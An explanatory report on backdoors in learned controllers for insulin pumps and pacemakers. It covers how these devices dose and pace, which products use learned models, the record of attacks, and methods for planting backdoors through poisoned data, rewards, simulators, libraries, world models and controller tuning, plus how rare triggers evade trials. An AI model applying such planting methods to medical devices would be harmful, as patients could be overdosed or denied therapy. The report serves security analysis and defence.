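# Backdoors in the learned models that control insulin pumps and pacemakers: how they arise, how they can be detected, and how safety is assured

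## What is a learned controller in a medical device, and what is a backdoor in one?

Insulin pumps and pacemakers are medical devices that measure something in the body and act on it without waiting for a person to decide. An insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin of someone with diabetes. When a control algorithm adjusts the pump using readings from a glucose sensor, the three together form an automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas. A pacemaker is an implant that monitors the heart's electrical activity and stimulates the muscle when the heart misses a beat. A related implant, the implantable defibrillator, can also end a lethal rhythm with a shock. In all of these devices, software called the controller uses the measurements to determine the therapy.

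Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as formulas and rules, but a learned controller gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error in a simulator. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a learned model. The model acts normally until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, appears, and then does what the attacker chose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that researchers have designed most backdoors for computer vision. Any claim about what a backdoor would do in a pump or a pacemaker therefore relies partly on inference from other settings, and how much inference it needs depends on how the devices work.

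### The insulin loop

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it as medication. Basal insulin is the steady background supply a person needs apart from meals. A bolus is a single larger dose, taken for a meal or to bring down a high glucose reading.

*Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) describes the design common among current products. A continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin, sends a reading to the controller, typically every five minutes. The controller calculates how much insulin the person needs and commands the pump to deliver it, and later readings reflect the result. Most systems are hybrids, in which the user still takes a bolus at meals and the controller handles the rest.

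Two delays make the controller's job hard. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood. Insulin delivered under the skin also takes time to act. According to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, rapid-acting insulin begins to work after about 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. The insulin that has been delivered but has yet to act is called insulin on board. A controller that ignored it would dose twice for the same high reading.

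Anyone can read the calculation in OpenAPS, an open-source system that people with diabetes assemble themselves. Nazzal, Alalfi and Cordy describe its steps in *A Survey on the Verification and Validation of Artificial Pancreas Software Systems*. The controller reads the current glucose level and the pump's settings and recent activity. It computes insulin on board from the time since each dose and how long insulin takes to peak and wear off. It then estimates where glucose will end up, using the correction factor, which is the fall in glucose expected from one unit of insulin in the user.

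A hypothetical patient has a basal rate of 0.8 units an hour, a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and a target glucose of 110 mg/dL. The sensor reads 210 mg/dL, and 1.2 units of insulin from an earlier correction are still active.

- Fall still to come from insulin on board: 1.2 × 50 = 60 mg/dL
- Expected eventual glucose: 210 − 60 = 150 mg/dL
- Extra insulin needed: (150 − 110) ÷ 50 = 0.8 units

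The controller can deliver those 0.8 units by raising the basal rate from 0.8 to 2.4 units an hour for half an hour. If its calculation had left out the insulin on board, it would have given (210 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2 units, and glucose would have fallen towards 50 mg/dL, below the conventional threshold of 70 mg/dL for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose).

Basic OpenAPS acts only through such temporary changes to the basal rate. It withholds insulin when glucose is below a threshold, until the level recovers. It cancels the temporary rate if glucose is rising but the estimate is below target, or if glucose is falling but the estimate is above target. Commercial systems differ in detail. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, a 2026 review, reports that they usually forecast 30 to 60 minutes ahead and commonly make adjustments every five minutes.

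### The pacing loop

A pacemaker runs a much faster loop. Leads, insulated wires that end in the heart, pick up the small voltage that accompanies each heartbeat. The device filters this signal and detects a beat when the voltage crosses a threshold. Each detected beat restarts a timer. If the timer runs out before the next beat, the device sends a pulse that makes the heart muscle contract, and the timer starts again. At a minimum rate of 60 beats a minute, the timer lasts one second. The device ignores the signal for a short refractory period after each beat so that it does not count the same beat twice.

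A pacemaker must sense heartbeats accurately to pace correctly. If it registers electrical noise as heartbeats, it withholds pulses that the heart needs, and if it misses real beats, it delivers pulses even though the heart is beating on its own.

A defibrillator has to make a harder decision. It measures the intervals between heartbeats, and when they become very short it must classify the rhythm. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver and move almost no blood, and the patient can die within minutes without a shock. A pulse that is fast because the patient is running upstairs needs no treatment, and an unnecessary shock is painful and can itself do harm. An insulin error usually takes longer to show, which leaves time for an alarm or a sugary drink, though insulin can't be removed once it is under the skin.

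### Where learning can enter

A model can learn to estimate the patient's state, which in the insulin loop means forecasting glucose or detecting that the person has started to eat. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* describes a crossover trial with meals that participants did not announce to the system. The investigators had also checked their machine-learning meal detector against the records of 150 people, with more than 115,000 meals. A meal detector is not strictly the controller, since something else may compute the dose, but a controller that receives a false meal estimate will dose for a meal the patient did not eat.

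A learned model can also choose the therapy itself. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a pilot trial of AIDANET, in which a small neural network controlled six adults' insulin for a week. The network replaced model predictive control, a conventional method that uses equations for the body to forecast glucose and picks the dose with the best forecast. Such a swap is mainly meant to save storage and computation. AIDANET's network needs 11 Kb of storage, while the previous version needed about 3,500 Kb. In another pilot trial, summarised by Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, a neural controller kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% for the predictive algorithm, with a sixth of the computation. Reinforcement learning departs further from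 conventional design because it finds a dosing rule, called a policy, by trial and reward, usually on simulated patients.

In heart devices, the obvious use for a learned model is classifying rhythms. A hand-written defibrillator rule compares the intervals between beats with fixed limits and may also check the shape of the signal. A learned classifier would learn which features matter from thousands of labelled recordings, then assign a label to a stretch of the same signal. That label would determine whether the device charges for a shock.

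The least conspicuous use of learning leaves a conventional controller in place and only sets its numbers. A PID controller is the standard example. Let *e* be the gap between measured glucose and target, and *T* the time between readings. The controller computes

insulin rate = Kp × *e* + Ki × (running sum of *e* × *T*) + Kd × (latest change in *e* ÷ *T*)

so that it responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the speed of change. A designer can fit the three constants to recorded data, and the result is a learned controller even though its formula is decades old. Predictive controllers have constants too. Pinsker, Dassau and colleagues (2022), in *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery*, tested one whose settings adapted every week to the user's data, on the reasoning that poorly chosen settings may limit what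 automation can achieve.

In most of these cases, a programmer cannot tell what a learned controller will do by reading it. A programmer can look at the OpenAPS rule for low glucose and see what it does at 60 mg/dL. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from Germany's federal office for information security, explains that the programmer of a neural network understands how the training worked but cannot work out from the network's internal numbers how it operates. The paper concludes that attacks on such a model essentially come to light only through its wrong behaviour. This makes a backdoor hard to detect, because the attacker can choose when the wrong behaviour occurs.

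### A definition of a backdoor

Write *f* for the clean model and *f′* for the compromised one. The input *x* is whatever the model receives: recent glucose readings, past doses and settings for an insulin controller, or a few seconds of electrical signal for a rhythm classifier. Let *x* + *t* stand for the same input with the trigger *t* in it. The compromised model has a backdoor if

*f′*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) on ordinary inputs, and

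*f′*(*x* + *t*) = *a* on inputs that carry the trigger,

where *a* is the output that the attacker chose, such as a full-rate dose while glucose is falling or the label "harmless" for a fibrillating heart. Berghoff and colleagues illustrate the idea with traffic signs: the compromised network reads stop signs correctly, but takes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit of 100.

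Many researchers use "trojan" interchangeably with "backdoor", as Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) do in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, a study of a mobile robot. NIST's glossary entry for "trojan" adds the condition that the trigger must be rare in normal operation. A controller that delivered too much insulin whenever its user ate breakfast, for example, would come under suspicion within a day.

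For most products, *f* is the hypothetical model that the same training would have produced without interference. The manufacturer has only *f′*, so it cannot compare the two. AIDANET is an exception because its network stands in for an existing algorithm. In a retrospective analysis, Rodrigues and colleagues found that 99% of the network's small doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Nothing suggests that this network has a backdoor, and the agreement is reassuring about ordinary use. But the comparison covers only the recorded inputs, so a backdoored network could match the original just as closely if its trigger never occurred in them.

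For a device that responds to the effects of its own earlier commands, ≈ has to hold over hours of treatment as well as for each command. In the invented patient above, a difference of 0.0317 units changes glucose by about 1.6 mg/dL, which is trivial. But at one command every five minutes, differences of that size in the same direction would add up to 0.38 units in an hour, or 19 mg/dL.

Feedback complicates the definition in another way. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted backdoors in PID controllers, and in a related conventional type, for cars that keep their distance or their lane automatically. Such a controller has only a handful of constants, too few to hold a secret branch that switches on when a pattern appears. The attack instead manipulates the tuning data to shift those constants, so that the car drives acceptably in normal traffic but over-responds to disturbances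 at one particular frequency. In the distance-keeping scenario, the triggering manoeuvre always led to a crash with the compromised controller and never with a clean one. Here *a* is more an unsafe course of events than a fixed output, and *t* is a pattern in time. The experiments covered only vehicles. Glucose responds far more slowly than a car does, so it is an open question whether anyone could exploit an insulin controller's constants in the same way. The work does show that a learned controller need not be large or opaque to contain a backdoor.

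### What a backdoor is not

An older meaning of "backdoor" in computing is a hidden access route, such as an undocumented password in a device's firmware (its built-in software). Berghoff and colleagues use the word in both senses, warning of backdoors in models and in the software frameworks that developers use to train them. A firmware backdoor sits in program code, where a reviewer can in principle find the offending lines, and it works equally well on a device with no learned component. Niu and Lam list attacks that researchers have demonstrated on insulin systems, including unauthorised remote control and the injection of false glucose readings, none of which depends on a corrupted model. Early experiments over unencrypted radio worked from at least 20 metres away. Such attacks can still be combined with a model backdoor, since an intruder with access to the firmware might replace the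 model, and one who can forge readings might supply a trigger.

An adversarial input exploits a weakness that nobody planted. Training only approximates the right answers, so even a model that hasn't been tampered with will always get some inputs wrong, and an attacker can search for one. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness and knows the trigger in advance. If the suspect model were replaced with one trained on clean data, the trigger should stop working, because the new model would lack the association it relied on. An adversarial input will often still work, since such inputs tend to transfer between models trained on similar data, as Berghoff and colleagues describe. Careful control over training data is therefore a sensible precaution against backdoors but does little against adversarial inputs.

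Data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data, is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also simply make a model worse. Crude poisoning lowers accuracy across the board, and NIST observes that standard performance measures usually reveal it. A backdoor barely changes those measures. In a borderline case, the attacker degrades the model for only one subgroup. An insulin controller, for example, could dose well for most adults and badly for small children. This attack has no trigger in the usual sense, since a patient only has to belong to the group to be affected, but an average over all patients might hide it almost as well as it would hide a backdoor.

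Accidental faults are the hardest to tell apart from backdoors, because the device may behave identically in both cases and the difference lies in whether someone intended the behaviour. Insulin systems can go wrong without any attacker. Niu and Lam mention that lying on the sensor during sleep can lower its readings, and that infusion sets can become blocked. A learned model may also respond badly to a harmless input because nothing like it occurred in training. If such an input is rare and the response extreme, the log would look much like that of an activated backdoor. The patient is in equal danger either way, but the distinction matters for testing because an attacker who knows the test plan can choose a trigger that it omits.

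### Planting and activation

A backdoor does harm only after two events. Someone has to plant it, either before or while the model is made or by altering the finished model, and later the trigger has to reach the device. Burbano and colleagues call these the offline and online phases of their attack. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use, although it also recognises that backdoors can be planted through source code or direct changes to the model. In a long-lived implant, years could separate the two events. The second might not require an attacker to be present if the trigger is a condition that eventually arises by itself.

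A defender can therefore intervene at more than one point. Protecting the data, the code and the finished model makes a backdoor harder to plant, and inspection may find one that was planted anyway. Authenticating the sensor's messages makes it harder to send a forged trigger, but doesn't prevent a trigger that the patient's own body produces. The remaining option is to contain the harm if the model misbehaves, using an independent safety limit, which is a simple, trusted component that checks every command before it reaches the patient. For the invented patient, a cap of 3 units an hour would allow the correction of 2.4 and block a command for 10, whether a backdoor, a forged reading or a programming mistake caused it.

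## Do pumps and pacemakers use learned models today, and has a backdoor been found in one?

Neural networks have dosed insulin in people, but apparently only in trials. As far as published descriptions show, the automated insulin systems on sale in late 2026 use older kinds of control algorithm. A systematic review of attacks on these systems lists no backdoor in a learned model, but it was not designed to look for one. We can conclude much less about pacemakers and defibrillators from this evidence about insulin systems.

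### Insulin systems on the market

*Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* sorts the commercial systems by algorithm. Most use model predictive control. One uses fuzzy logic, which turns a clinician's reasoning into rules about loose conditions such as "high" or "falling fast". The iLet uses an adaptive algorithm that needs only the user's body weight to start, and then only a rough description of each meal. The table lists these products alongside experimental systems from Rodrigues and colleagues' review of randomised trials.

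| System | What decides the dose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX, Control-IQ, DBLG1, Omnipod 5 | Model predictive control | On sale |
| MiniMed 780G | PID | On sale |
| MD-Logic | Fuzzy logic | On sale |
| iLet | Adaptive algorithm | On sale |
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | Neural network that imitates a predictive controller | Trial |
| AIDANET, miniature version | Neural network that imitates a predictive controller | Trial |
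| Exercise-aware controllers | Conventional controller, plus a neural network that can suspend insulin | Trial |

Manufacturers can keep an algorithm for years. According to *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, the MiniMed 670G became the first approved automated insulin delivery system in 2016. It used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control with an adjustment for insulin already given. The 770G, approved in 2020, used the same algorithm.

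None of the marketed systems in the table is described as a neural network, but some do learn. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* explains that CamAPS FX starts from the user's weight and total daily insulin, then keeps recalculating how sensitive the user is to insulin and how long a dose stays active. Because it learns these values from one person, bad data from their sensor should distort only their treatment. If a manufacturer instead trains one network and copies it into every device, every user gets whatever that network learned.

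The list may soon need revising because manufacturers are releasing and testing new algorithms. In June 2026, Insulet began rolling out a new version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm, which it called the most significant upgrade since the 2022 launch (Fierce Biotech, *Insulet debuts latest enhancements to popular Omnipod insulin delivery system*). Beta Bionics (2026), which makes the iLet, has asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear a new dosing algorithm called 3D Intelligence. MiniMed (2026) has a fully closed-loop system under investigation. Bellini (2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*) describes the first human trial of another MiniMed algorithm, Vivera, which tested in 24 adults whether it could keep glucose on target without meal announcements. None of this shows that a neural network is on its way to market. 3D Intelligence may not contain one despite its name, and engineers can try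 to automate mealtime dosing with or without one.

### Testing the claim that no system uses a deep network

In a version of *GlucOS*, a security design for insulin systems, dated October 2025, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues state that no existing automated insulin system uses a deep neural network (one with many layers of computation). They think the industry's caution is sound because older methods give consistent results on a physiological basis that people can check, whereas a network is a black box whose wrong prediction could be lethal.

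The 2026 classification supports the claim for products on sale. The claim was already out of date for all systems, including experimental ones, because a network had controlled pumps in a trial published in 2024. It could still be defended by reading "deep" strictly, since the AIDANET network takes up only 11 Kb. But small size doesn't rule out a backdoor, because researchers have planted backdoors in vehicle controllers that have only a handful of constants.

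At least one marketed glucose monitor also uses a neural network, though it does not control insulin dosing. Niu and Lam cite the One Drop Blood Glucose Monitoring System, which they describe as FDA-approved and which forecasts glucose with a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network. A false forecast could still mislead the user, but it would affect a dose only if a person acted on it.

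### The neural-network artificial pancreas

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia conducted the 2024 trial. They ran the university's own model predictive controller on simulated patients with a wide range of bodies and habits for about 4.5 million simulated days, then trained a network to reproduce the controller's doses. According to the trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), investigators had already tested the original controller in three randomised trials. The protocol classes both the network and the original controller as investigational devices.

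Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one on each controller, in random order. Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the trial as open-label, so there was no blinding. Rodrigues and colleagues give the results:

| Measure | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
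| Mean glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Time to compute a dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

After adjustment, time in range differed by 0.63 percentage points. The investigators also ran both algorithms on identical inputs, and their recommendations differed by 0.031 units an hour on average. That is close agreement for ordinary treatment, but much weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because a single dangerous command can barely change the average. At one command every five minutes, the sessions on the network contained about 3,600 commands. If one had been wrong by 10 units an hour, the average difference would have risen by less than 0.003 units an hour.

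The trial was too small to establish formally that the network was no worse than the original, and it took place in a hotel, which is an easier setting than daily life. Its investigators raised the black-box problem and called for rigorous training procedures, external safety supervision and regulatory oversight. Kovatchev describes the study as the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas in the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), which also says the system needs more research before patients can use it. The team hopes that later versions will improve by learning from thousands of users. This would change security greatly, since the 2024 network learned from data that the laboratory generated itself.

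### Successors and other learned parts

*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a week-long pilot of AIDANET, a system from the same university, in which six adults went about their normal lives instead of staying in a hotel. Time in range was 67.7% when they left meals entirely to the system and 70.5% when they used a simplified meal bolus. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, a conference abstract, describes a larger comparison at three sites, in which 34 adults, young adults and adolescents used the neural-network version for five days without announcing meals.

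Other trials carry the AIDANET name. PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists one that began in September 2025 with a target of 40 participants, and TrialX lists *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm* as recruiting. UCSF's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of AIDANET in Children Age 6-13 Years* extends the testing to a group with less room for dosing errors. However, AIDANET has been through several versions, so a trial with that name may not have used the network. The multicentre randomised trial in *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) may not have used it either, because a conventional algorithm can also fully automate insulin delivery.

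Learned models have also entered trials in less visible roles. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a comparison of two exercise-aware insulin systems that shared one safety layer. The layer used a long short-term memory network (a type of neural network for sequences) to forecast low glucose and suspend insulin in advance. Time below range was about 1% with both systems, a good result. But a learned safety layer could itself contain a backdoor. If a trigger stopped the layer from acting, the patient would lose the protection that the designers were counting on.

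Human checks may not catch a bad recommendation either. In a Chinese hospital trial from the same review, a machine-learning system proposed insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, and physicians adopted 98.9% of its proposals. The proposals were good, so accepting them was reasonable. But a physician who has seen hundreds of sensible doses may struggle to notice a bad one, though the trial did not test this.

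### Learned models in heart devices

The harm a backdoor could do in a heart device depends largely on where the model runs. A rhythm classifier on a hospital server, or in a monitor that only records, sorts the heart's signals for a clinician. If a backdoor made it label a dangerous rhythm as harmless, the clinician might never look at the recording and treatment could come too late, but the classifier could not withhold a pacing pulse. A backdoored classifier inside a defibrillator could, within seconds, block a needed shock, and a backdoored controller inside a pacemaker could mistime every beat. A product advertised as using learned rhythm analysis may therefore not use a learned model to control therapy.

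The insulin trials are only indirect evidence of how soon learned models might control pacing. The networks in those trials were small and fast, so model size need not rule out running one in an implant. But an implant has to run for years on its battery, replacing it requires surgery, and a pacing error takes effect much faster than an insulin error. These are good reasons to keep a learned model on a server, where engineers can correct it easily. Whether every manufacturer has done so would have to be checked device by device.

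### The record of attacks

Niu and Lam trace the demonstrated attacks on insulin pumps to 2011, when researchers worked out the entire wireless protocol of a commercial system that had no standard encryption. They could listen in, replay old messages and alter commands. At a security conference the following year, an engineer showed that an attacker could deliver a fatal dose from 300 feet away. In 2018 Medtronic warned that someone nearby could copy a remote control's radio signals and trigger an unwanted bolus. A 2023 Medtronic recall notice concerned unauthorised wireless control of a pump.

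The review's table of attacks has 16 entries. Eleven are laboratory experiments, three are theoretical, and two are the Medtronic notices, which describe what an attacker could do. Three of the experiments targeted learned models, all using altered readings as adversarial inputs. In one, changes of about 1 mg/dL to the glucose readings led a reinforcement-learning controller to do disproportionate harm over time. Niu and Lam acknowledge that an attacker could also influence a model during training, but their table contains no example of a planted backdoor.

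How much this absence means depends on how they searched. They combined names for automated insulin delivery with words such as "attack", "hijack" and "security" in five databases, covering 2010 to February 2025. They found 53 relevant papers this way and 23 more by following citations. They did not search for "backdoor", "trojan" or "poisoning", though a paper on any of these would probably also have used the word "attack". The search has two larger gaps. It covered only insulin systems, so it is no evidence about pacemakers, and it ended before much of the recent work on neural controllers.

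Even with better search terms, a literature review can find only what somebody has noticed and published, and a dormant backdoor does nothing that anyone would notice. Marketed pumps seem to contain few trained networks in which a backdoor could be hidden, and this is a better reason to doubt that one exists in them than the lack of published reports.

### How likely is the threat?

The same record also gives reason to doubt that an attacker would use a backdoor, since there are easier ways to hurt a particular person. Niu and Lam rate the capability needed for a replay attack as low, because the attacker only intercepts a message and sends it again. They rate the capability needed for two of the three attacks on learned models as high, because the attacker must know or estimate the model's internal numbers. A backdoor would generally require more, since someone has to gain access to the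 training process or the finished model and then wait for the trigger.

Accidental errors may be a larger danger than any attacker. Venugopalan and colleagues count 1,192 lines of code, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branching points in the OpenAPS function that calculates doses. Code this complex can easily contain errors, even when anyone can read it. A manufacturer that doesn't yet use a learned model could reasonably spend a limited budget on encryption and code review before backdoor defenses.

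However, a single corrupted model could reach every user of a product, while a radio attack has to happen within range of its victim. Updates can also spread quickly. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* lists remote software updates among the pump's features, and Beta Bionics plans over-the-air updates for its new pump. A single dosing algorithm can serve thousands of people. One analysis of the MiniMed 780G covered 14,211 users aged 56 and over.

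Hidden behaviour can also go unnoticed during a long period of normal use, especially when few people use the device. Suppose a trigger arises by chance once in every 100,000 dosing decisions. Six people using a controller for a week, as in the AIDANET pilot, generate about 12,000 decisions, so there is roughly an 89% chance that the trigger never occurs during the trial. With 10,000 users, the same controller makes 2.88 million decisions a day, and the trigger would occur about 29 times daily. The trigger rate and the 10,000 users are hypothetical, and an attacker could choose a much rarer trigger or supply it deliberately.

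The sceptic can rightly answer that the same trial would also miss an equally rare accidental fault, and that accidents need no attacker. Some defences are therefore worth having whichever side is right. The main disagreement is over what attackers will find easiest in future. Newer pumps encrypt and authenticate their messages, which makes the old radio attacks harder, though Niu and Lam warn that strong encryption still leaves other routes open. If neural networks then replace predictive controllers in commercial pumps, tampering with a model becomes possible and relatively more attractive. For the pumps on sale in 2026, the sceptic has the stronger argument, mainly because those pumps largely lack neural networks to tamper with.

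## How could a backdoor get into the model?

Many people help build and maintain a learned controller. Clinics and trial volunteers supply data, and outside developers write simulators and software libraries. The manufacturer's engineers then tune the model, shrink it to fit a small processor and send out updates for years. Someone with access at any of these stages might plant a backdoor, but what they could change and how much skill they would need depend on the stage. Researchers have demonstrated attacks at most of these stages, mainly on games, robots and vehicles. None of these experiments used a controller that doses insulin or paces a heart.

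### Patient data and recorded doses

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, assume an attacker with an ordinary job, such as radiology technician, data analyst or research coordinator. The attacker can add or change records as part of that job but has no access to the training code. For an insulin controller, the attacker might work at a trial site, a clinic that uploads pump histories, or a contractor that cleans the files.

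One of the hypothetical attacks that Abtahi and colleagues describe needs no insider. Over 12 to 18 months, 200 to 500 recruits would book medical appointments and recite scripted symptoms, which would enter the records as genuine. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000, but they know of no precedent and rate their confidence as low. The University of Virginia team hopes to build a dosing network that learns from its users' uploads. Such a network could be open to a similar attack, because anyone who owns the device could upload false readings.

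The effect of the false records depends on how the controller learns. The networks in the insulin trials learned by imitating an existing controller. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra et al., 2025) showed that simple edits to a dataset of demonstrations could plant a backdoor in a model trained this way. The attackers needed neither a reward signal nor access to the model's internal numbers. Of all the attacks on learned controllers, this one is closest in method to the insulin trials. But the demonstrations in the 2024 trial were the laboratory's own, so an attacker would have needed access to its files.

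A company might instead use offline reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns a dosing policy from logs of past treatment, because letting an untrained controller experiment on patients would be unsafe. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors by putting misleading experiences into such logs. They suggest poisoning 10% of the data, a rate that preserved the agent's normal performance in most cases. Replacing genuine records and adding false ones produced agents whose performance differed by only 0.9% on average, but adding records enlarges the dataset, which a developer is more likely to notice. A tenth of a medical dataset is a lot to corrupt. If 50 clinics contributed equally, the attacker would have to corrupt as much data as five of them supplied.

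### Rewards and simulators

In reinforcement learning, an attacker can also alter the reward, which is the score the model is trained to maximise. For insulin, the reward would be high when glucose is in range and low during hypoglycaemia. In 2020, Kiourti and colleagues published TrojDRL, an early backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning. They inserted a trigger into some of the training observations and changed the rewards so that the attacker's chosen action received the highest reward whenever the trigger was present.

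Later attacks needed less poisoned data. *SleeperNets*, by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), sets the false rewards after examining completed training episodes. It worked with less than 0.05% of the data poisoned, in robot navigation, video games, driving and stock trading. But the attacker needs deep access to the victim's computer, often through malicious software that can read and write its memory. An attacker with that much control over a manufacturer's training machine could do harm in many other ways.

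Earlier attackers had mostly picked the trigger by rule of thumb. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised when to introduce it during training, which input it should alter and what value that input should take. They tested three learning algorithms on nine simulated tasks. With one widely used algorithm, the attack succeeded 97% to almost 100% of the time on the four tasks they highlight. When they poisoned a simulated hopping robot from the start of training, its normal performance stayed near zero, which a developer would notice. Their attack therefore starts only after the ordinary policy has stopped improving. This means a normal training curve is weak evidence that nobody poisoned the model late in training.

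All of these attackers could interfere with the training process directly. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, asked what the developer of a simulator could do alone. Many robotics simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the user's own code computes the reward, so the simulator's developer can neither see nor change it. The attack, called Daze, works through the consequences of actions:

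1. Now and then the simulator puts the trigger into the state it returns.
2. If the learner responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulation continues as if the trigger had never appeared.
3. If the learner does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and carries out random actions instead.

Random actions nearly always score badly, so the learner comes to choose the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the method works for any task in which acting at random is never the best policy. Insulin dosing clearly meets that condition. In a demonstration with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the trigger made the robot accelerate across an intersection and crash into another robot.

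The University of Virginia network also learned from simulated patients, and a company doing the same might download a simulator or rent one online. A patient simulator should be easier to check than a physics engine for robots, because a reviewer can enter known doses and compare the glucose curve with published equations. That check would catch Daze only if the test runs included the trigger, or if the reviewer looked for doses that the simulator had not carried out as commanded.

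Backdoors that work in simulation may work less well on a physical device. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested backdoors on a real TurtleBot that steered by camera and laser rangefinder. The attackers could place a printed patch on the floor in the camera's view but could not control the rangefinder's readings. Every attack poisoned 5% of the training steps. With the most common learning algorithm, TrojDRL made the robot perform the attacker's manoeuvre in 34.5% of trials and *SleeperNets* in 21.3%. Huang and colleagues' own attack, which trained the robot on a family of similar patches, succeeded in 83.5%. Without a patch, their backdoored robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a robot without a backdoor.

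Huang and colleagues ran the older attacks themselves, so those attacks may have scored lower than they could have. Still, their explanation for the low scores is plausible and applies to pumps. An insulin controller combines glucose readings with insulin on board and the user's settings. An attacker who could forge the readings would usually not control the other inputs, so the model would receive the same forged pattern alongside many different values of those inputs. Success rates near 100% from simulations in which the attacker controls every input probably overstate how often an attack would succeed on a pump.

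### Purchased and pretrained components

Developers usually assemble their training software from shared libraries, and a corrupted library can affect every model built with it. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the rollout buffer, the component that stores an agent's recent experience during training. The altered buffer checked the stored images for a trigger and changed the rewards when it found one, leaving the developer's own code and data untouched.

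A manufacturer that suspects its model can't remove this backdoor by retraining with the same buffer, even from scratch with a new network design, because the buffer would plant it again. In tests on six Atari games, the agent took the attacker's action on between 23% (Space Invaders) and 100% (Beam Rider) of the steps where the trigger was present. Vyas and colleagues point out that attackers have already slipped malicious code into widely used software, including a package that some users of the machine-learning library PyTorch installed. Those incidents didn't involve model backdoors, but they show that an attacker could realistically get the access needed to plant one.

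A developer can also buy or download a model that someone else has trained. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which are learned simulators that predict how a situation will change after each possible action. A separate controller uses these predictions to choose an action. In their scenario, the attacker supplies only the finished world model. The victim writes the controller, trains it on clean data where necessary, and never sees the trigger.

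The poisoned world model converts any image containing the trigger into one internal state. In the version aimed at controllers that learn from predictions, the model predicts that, from that state, the attacker's chosen action will keep things stable and every other action will lead to a bad, irreversible outcome. A controller trained on those predictions learns to choose the attacker's action, even though nobody has tampered with the controller itself. In the strongest settings, the attack controlled every step on which the trigger appeared, and normal behaviour returned when the trigger disappeared. All the tests took place in simulation.

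This attack matters to pump makers because the model predictive control in most insulin systems on sale also uses forecasts to choose doses. If a manufacturer replaced its equations that model the body with a purchased network containing a backdoor, a reviewer could read every line of the dose-picking code and find nothing wrong. It is unknown whether the attack would work on insulin pumps, since Riaño and colleagues worked with camera images and had to design separate attacks for different kinds of controller.

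A medical developer would also demand better normal performance than Riaño and colleagues, who count an attack as well hidden if the controller keeps at least about 75% of its clean success. The neural controller in the 2024 insulin trial nearly matched the original, and one that had lost a quarter of its normal performance to a backdoor would never have reached the patients.

### Parameter tuning: the BADControl attack

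The BADControl attack on cars, by Burbano and colleagues, enters through the recorded data that engineers use to set a controller's constants. The researchers tested it on PID controllers and on the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies each measured quantity by a fixed number and adds the results. The LQR tuning method sets those numbers to keep both the errors and the control effort small.

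The attack relies on the fact that any feedback system responds more strongly to some rhythms than to others. A child's swing is a familiar example, since small pushes at the right interval build up a large movement. Engineers measure this with the frequency response, and the largest value is the peak gain:

peak gain = the maximum, over all frequencies, of (size of the system's response ÷ size of the disturbance)

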